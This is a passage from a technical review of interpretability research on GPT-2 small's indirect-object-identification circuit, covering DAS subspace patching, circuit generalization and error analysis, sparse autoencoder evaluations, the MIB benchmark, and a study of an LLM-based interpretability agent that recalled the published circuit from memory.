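Wu, Geiger and colleagues' re-analysis of IOI shows why accuracy can be misleading here. They trained DAS on each layer 8 head separately, and every head scored 0%, including 8.6 and 8.10, two of Wang's four S-inhibition heads. Together those two scored less than 20%. Several heads share the position signal, so changing one rarely flips the answer. If the MLP's 4.2% accuracy means that it contains nothing relevant, 0% should mean the same for head 8.6. Wu, Geiger and colleagues don't draw that conclusion about the head, and say instead that the signal is spread over many heads.

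The rest of the re-analysis agrees well with the original circuit. At END, accuracy was 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer, while accuracy at the MLP outputs stayed at 0% throughout the model. DAS was then trained on all the heads of a layer together, leaving out one at a time. Leaving out heads 6 and 10 did the most damage in layer 8, as did leaving out heads 3 and 9 in layer 7. These are Wang's four S-inhibition heads. In layer 9, the most important head was 9.9, one of the name movers. Other heads also contributed, and recovering the IO name from layer 9 took up to 11 of its 12 heads, so the signal may be spread across more heads than a short list suggests.

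Both sides therefore agree that attention heads in GPT-2 small carry the position signal and the layer 8 MLP does not. They disagree about whether the positive result DAS produced in the MLP was misleading or simply weak.

### What changed in the published version

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published a revised version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* at ICLR, with Geiger, the second author of the reply, now among the authors. The IOI figures are the same. The claims around them are narrower in several places:

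- The abstract now says that "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions can create illusions.
- The introduction says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.
- They still expect the problem to be common, but state that they have not proved it and offer an informal argument.
- A second experiment, on recalling facts, had linked these patches to a technique for editing facts in a model's weights. The preprint argued for the link in both directions, and the ICLR paper argues only that a patch implies an equivalent edit.

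The remark about overfitting responds to a complaint in the reply. The facts experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer. Overfitting doesn't explain the IOI result, which held for names and a template not used in training.

Makelov and colleagues also strengthened one of their claims. They now say that a direction in the residual stream *cannot* be dormant in their sense, because everything earlier layers contribute at a given position passes through the stream. They still recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking the result with more than its effect on the output.

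### Later tests

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally why patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the three effects are +4, −4 and +4, and the total is 4.

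By this standard, both of the IOI directions are inflated. Patching the MLP direction has an effect about 55 percentage points larger than patching its whole activation, and the faithful direction has an excess of 17 points. Since even the faithful direction has an excess, an excess alone doesn't make a direction illusory. Nor is a bigger effect evidence of a cleaner signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the DAS training objective, which usually rewards larger changes in the output. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the real change in input, most of the excess disappeared.

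Tanyel and Ayvaz's results also weaken the advice to stay in the residual stream. In six small models, DAS showed effects at residual stream locations where patching the entire state had no significant effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice but adds another safeguard. It chooses subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, without rewarding them for changing the output. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's analysis, this safeguard matters more than staying in the residual stream.

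The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends routinely running interpretability methods on randomised networks to check whether the methods return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. The random MLP was such a control, and DAS returned an explanation for it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily DAS exploits idle pathways by adding some to GPT-2 small and three larger models. The added pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off shows which patches depended on them. DAS seems to use whichever pathway is easier. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes went through the added pathways, except with one kind of pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, at most 7% did.

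They then looked for the same problem in unmodified models by keeping later MLP neurons within their ranges from ordinary runs and measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. For IOI in GPT-2 small, only 0.3% of successful DAS patches depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. When they prevented DAS from using the direction it had first found or any of the four directions along which activations vary most, it still succeeded on 12.3% of prompts. None of those 210 successes depended on activity outside the ordinary ranges.

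This is encouraging for DAS in the residual stream, where Liu and Chen made all their patches, but they did not re-test the direction in the layer 8 MLP. Their check can also miss patches that succeed through planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of these patches when individual neurons were visibly abnormal, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

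## Is the circuit sound enough to serve as an answer key for other methods?

Makelov and colleagues needed only the circuit's list of heads to check what DAS had found. Other evaluations also need the variables the heads pass along, or the algorithm they are supposed to carry out, and the algorithm has held up worst of the three.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, built two kinds of prompt in which this happens. DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". TripleIO prompts add a second, "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" appears three times. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

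| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model still prefers "Mary". These averages correspond to odds of about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO and 3 to 1 on TripleIO, compared with 33 to 1 on ordinary prompts. Repeating the right name weakens this preference, as Wang and colleagues had found with similar prompts.

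More surprisingly, the circuit beats the full model on prompts where both names repeat, which its own algorithm cannot solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers run a circuit on its own, and called the effect S2 hacking. The circuit uses its duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John", so mean-ablating everything outside the circuit also erases those heads' signal at the second "Mary". The only remaining signal of repetition is the one about "John", so the ablation itself marks "John" as the name to avoid. This does no harm on ordinary prompts, where only "John" repeats.

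The effect is visible in individual heads such as S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The other three S-inhibition heads attend more to "John" even in the full model, which probably explains why the model usually still gets the answer right.

To repair the circuit, Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections for the second "Mary", two for each of five heads (three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads). The circuit then recovered 77% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO. With ten more connections restored for the third "Mary", it recovered 79% on TripleIO. Restoring the paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring those from other words made the circuit match the model less closely.

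They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, since the repaired versions use the same 26 heads. This is fair for the heads, because the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects when they repeated the path patching on the new prompts. The overlap in connections (92% and 85%) is weaker evidence, because they made the new circuits by adding to the old one.

The second step of the algorithm does need rewriting. Repetition marks a name for suppression, and when both names are repeated, the model somehow compares them. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 determines the outcome, because it attends more to whichever name came first, and both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when that name is the IO. But stronger attention to the first name ought to mark it more clearly as a repeat, which should make the model do worse when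 the IO comes first. They left the details to later work.

In August 2026 a forum user ran a smaller check on 128 matched pairs of prompts, in which John and Mary went to either "Mary Park" or "Cedar Park". The model preferred the correct name 94.5% of the time with "Mary Park" and 95.4% with "Cedar Park", and the average logit difference was only 0.23 lower with "Mary Park". The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a real repeat, while the S-inhibition heads mostly still attended to "John". The result is preliminary, the user did no patching, and a name inside a place name may not count as a second mention of the person. Still, it is consistent with the DoubleIO study's finding that detecting a repeat is not enough to suppress a name.

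### The errors that the circuit leaves out

GPT-2 small also makes occasional mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts, and a complete explanation should account for them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which the model ranked the repeated name above the correct one. With mean ablation, the original circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on 15.2% of those it got wrong.

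Only two names compete, so a coin toss would reproduce half of the model's errors. The circuit reproduces fewer because it nearly always picks the right name, even when the model picks the wrong one. Close calls don't fully explain this, since the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the prompts that the model answered correctly by equally small margins. Circuits found by three search algorithms did little better, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of errors, although all three algorithms aimed to match the model's whole output distribution, not just its right answers.

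With resample ablation, the original circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the model on correct prompts drops to 91.2%. Some of the increase in reproduced errors may come from noise, which pushes any two-way choice towards 50%.

To find what the original circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues then searched 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one kind of position, and kept 63. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, these additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the scores towards the repeated name, with the same loss of agreement on correct prompts, reproduced 20.4%.

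The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost 106 correct answers, so its overall agreement with the model barely changed. The case for the larger circuit therefore depends on what the added heads do. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information these heads carried from the object word (such as "bone" in a prompt where Courtney gives "a bone" to Sara) with information from "snack", and the circuit gave the right name again on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

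So the object being given can affect which name the model predicts, although the three-step algorithm leaves it out. Much of that influence passes through the S-inhibition heads. Five first-layer heads have a second, smaller influence by changing how the model represents the IO name before the name movers attend to it. Both findings add inputs to the original account without replacing its later stages. However, they come from one extension of one circuit. On a further 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points, above the limit of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues set for the search.

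### A yardstick for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into parts that a person might be able to name. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation *a* as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ b + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ

Here *b* is a constant vector, the *u*'s are the features and the *f*'s are their strengths, which are never negative and mostly zero. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total strength. Nobody labels the features in advance, and the training objective does not require them to mean anything. Researchers can't check a dictionary against the model's true features, because they are training the SAE to find them.

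Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used IOI to get around this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. The circuit research had identified three properties of a prompt that matter to the heads: the IO name, the S name and which of the two comes first. They computed one feature for each value of each property. The feature for "IO is Mary", for example, is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the IO, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three features, one per property. To change the IO from Mary to Mike, they subtracted the "IO is Mary" feature and added the "IO is Mike" feature.

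They compared these supervised dictionaries with SAEs in three tests, applied to whole groups of heads at once because changing a single head has little effect:

1. **Sufficiency and necessity.** They replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. They then removed the reconstruction, keeping only the average and the leftover error, and checked whether performance fell as far as under mean ablation.
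2. **Sparse editing.** They changed one property by removing and adding a limited number of features, then checked whether the model predicted the same word as when they patched in activations from a prompt where that property really differed. An algorithm chose the features separately for each prompt, so an SAE could succeed with features that matched none of the three properties.
3. **Interpretability.** They measured how well each feature's activity matched a description such as "the IO is Mary", and whether features with good matches affected the answer as described.

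The editing test separated the dictionaries most clearly.

| Dictionary | Training data | Features changed | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled IOI prompts | One out, one in | Over 80% agreement with the real change |
| SAE | IOI prompts | 2 to 6 | Changes position, and the IO name slightly |
| SAE | Web text | Often 32 or more | Some control, at the cost of removing most of the activation |

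(The test says little about the S name, because changing it hardly alters the model's predictions.)

As a baseline, they trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the features frozen at their random starting directions. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on IOI, but about as well as SAEs trained on web text. By this measure, the web-text SAEs offered no more control than sums of random directions.

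Both kinds of SAE nevertheless did fairly well on interpretability. Many features matched a simple description, and the descriptions agreed with the known roles of the heads. A researcher who looked only at these descriptions would have missed the SAEs' failure to control the model.

*Feature occlusion* is one of two patterns in the SAEs trained on IOI that help explain the poor editing. It occurs when an SAE learns features for a slightly stronger signal and misses a weaker one. The attention queries of name mover 10.0 carry both the IO and S names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned features for individual IO names but few for S names. The supervised IO features were slightly longer vectors than the S features, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the IO signal, the SAEs began to learn features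 for S names.

In *feature over-splitting*, an SAE splits a property with two values across many features. The SAEs represented position, for example, with ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Similar features appeared with different random seeds and training data, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with enough random features had a lower training loss than one with exactly one feature per cluster, so the training objective itself can favour splitting.

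Makelov and colleagues gave two main caveats. They had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and they had chosen the three properties themselves, so a dictionary organised around other concepts could score badly without being wrong. Their supervised features partly address the second caveat because they pass the same tests. A richer set of properties, which paired each name with its position, also produced features similar to the original ones.

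This use of IOI depends less on the circuit being complete than the earlier tests do. It relies on the heads as places to intervene and the three properties as things to change, not on the three-step algorithm or the 87% score. The supervised edits check both the heads and the properties directly. One remaining weakness is that none of the three properties covers the object word, so an SAE feature for "bone" would match none of them, though it could explain some of the model's errors.

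### Better SAEs, and the limits of the improvement

The caveat about tuning mattered. In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda called their earlier choice of SAEs unfair. They improved the training and picked the SAEs whose edits came closest to the real change in activations. They also limited each edit to swapping two features, as the supervised edits do.

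Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, came close to the supervised features. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features, did better than gated SAEs in most comparisons when *k* was set to 3 to match the three properties. SAE edits still removed more of the original activation than supervised edits did. The SAE features for the IO name resembled the supervised ones, but the features for position did not, probably because the SAEs were still splitting position across several features.

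In the version they published at ICLR in 2025, Makelov, Lange and Nanda therefore describe the newer SAEs as competitive with supervised features. This reverses the preprint's conclusion only for SAEs trained on IOI prompts. The follow-up used 20,000 such prompts and trained for 2,000 epochs. The result shows that an SAE can represent the right features when its training data contains little else, but researchers exploring an unfamiliar model usually train SAEs on general text.

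Other evidence on that harder case is less favourable. *SAGE* (2024) repeated the comparison with residual-stream SAEs and found its supervised features without using the IOI circuit. Edits using the supervised features succeeded over 90% of the time. With the SAEs, even 16 changes often failed to alter the S name or the order of the names, although the dictionary with 128,000 features reconstructed activations better than the one with 32,000.

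*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the circuit differently, to find out where SAEs lose information, and a rough map of which heads do what was enough for that. The researchers replaced each layer's attention output in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the damage with that from mean ablation. The reconstructions were inadequate in the first layer and in the later layers that contain the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so they could not trace IOI end to end through SAE features. They suspected that the late SAEs lacked features for the negative name movers.

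A later audit shows that a convincing feature label can mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and looked for SAE features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It was labelled "cryptographic keys", but it was responding to prompts in which someone gives "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts and 7.5% of the rest.

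Removing the feature did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simple classifier predicted failure equally well from the raw activations and from the top 100 SAE features. In four repeats with other random prompts, a different feature ranked first each time, while the failure rate on keys prompts stayed at 75% or more.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the first word the model produced was the IO name, so a natural continuation such as "gave the keys to *the*" counted as a failure. They reported an overall accuracy of 79.7%, which is therefore not comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. They showed that the object affects what GPT-2 small writes next, but not that it makes the model choose the wrong person.

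### Benchmarks that no longer need the published answer

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, keeps IOI as one of its four tasks but mostly stops using the original circuit as the answer key. It runs each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures how closely the resulting circuits match the full model. A separate private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

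Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to implement an IOI circuit they had designed, so that the right connections were known. On GPT-2 small, exact patching of every connection had the best score for matching the model's behaviour, with an average gap of 0.02 (0 is perfect). But on the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28 for picking out the right connections (1 is perfect), below the random control's 0.44. This may be partly because they gave this slow method fewer examples. Still, a method that finds a circuit matching one model's behaviour well may not find the right connections in another model.

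In a second track, methods must find where a model represents a particular variable. The baseline tests for IOI still rely on Wang and colleagues' list of heads, since they search only the heads identified there in GPT-2 small. Overall, DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. That comparison used SAEs from two newer models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so it isn't direct evidence about SAEs of GPT-2 small.

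The circuit's fame creates a further problem when the method under test is itself a language model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. The agent received the heads of a known circuit, proposed roles for them, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. On six circuits, the agent came reasonably close to human researchers.

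When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed the head classes, their roles and the individual heads without running any experiments. The list was nearly right, but it included two extra heads among the duplicate token heads, and one of those two is a previous token head. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. The agent's prior knowledge was not obvious from its ordinary work, because it did not mention recognising the task, mostly used its own terms and still made mistakes.

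One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the results, since scrambling them would not have affected an agent working from memory alone. The stable accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled gaps from memory or detected the real pattern despite the noise.

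They also propose a score that doesn't rely on a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original IOI classes scored 0.21, random groupings −0.28 and the agent's groupings 0.03 on average. This modestly supports the original classes, which Wang and his co-authors did not design with this test in mind.
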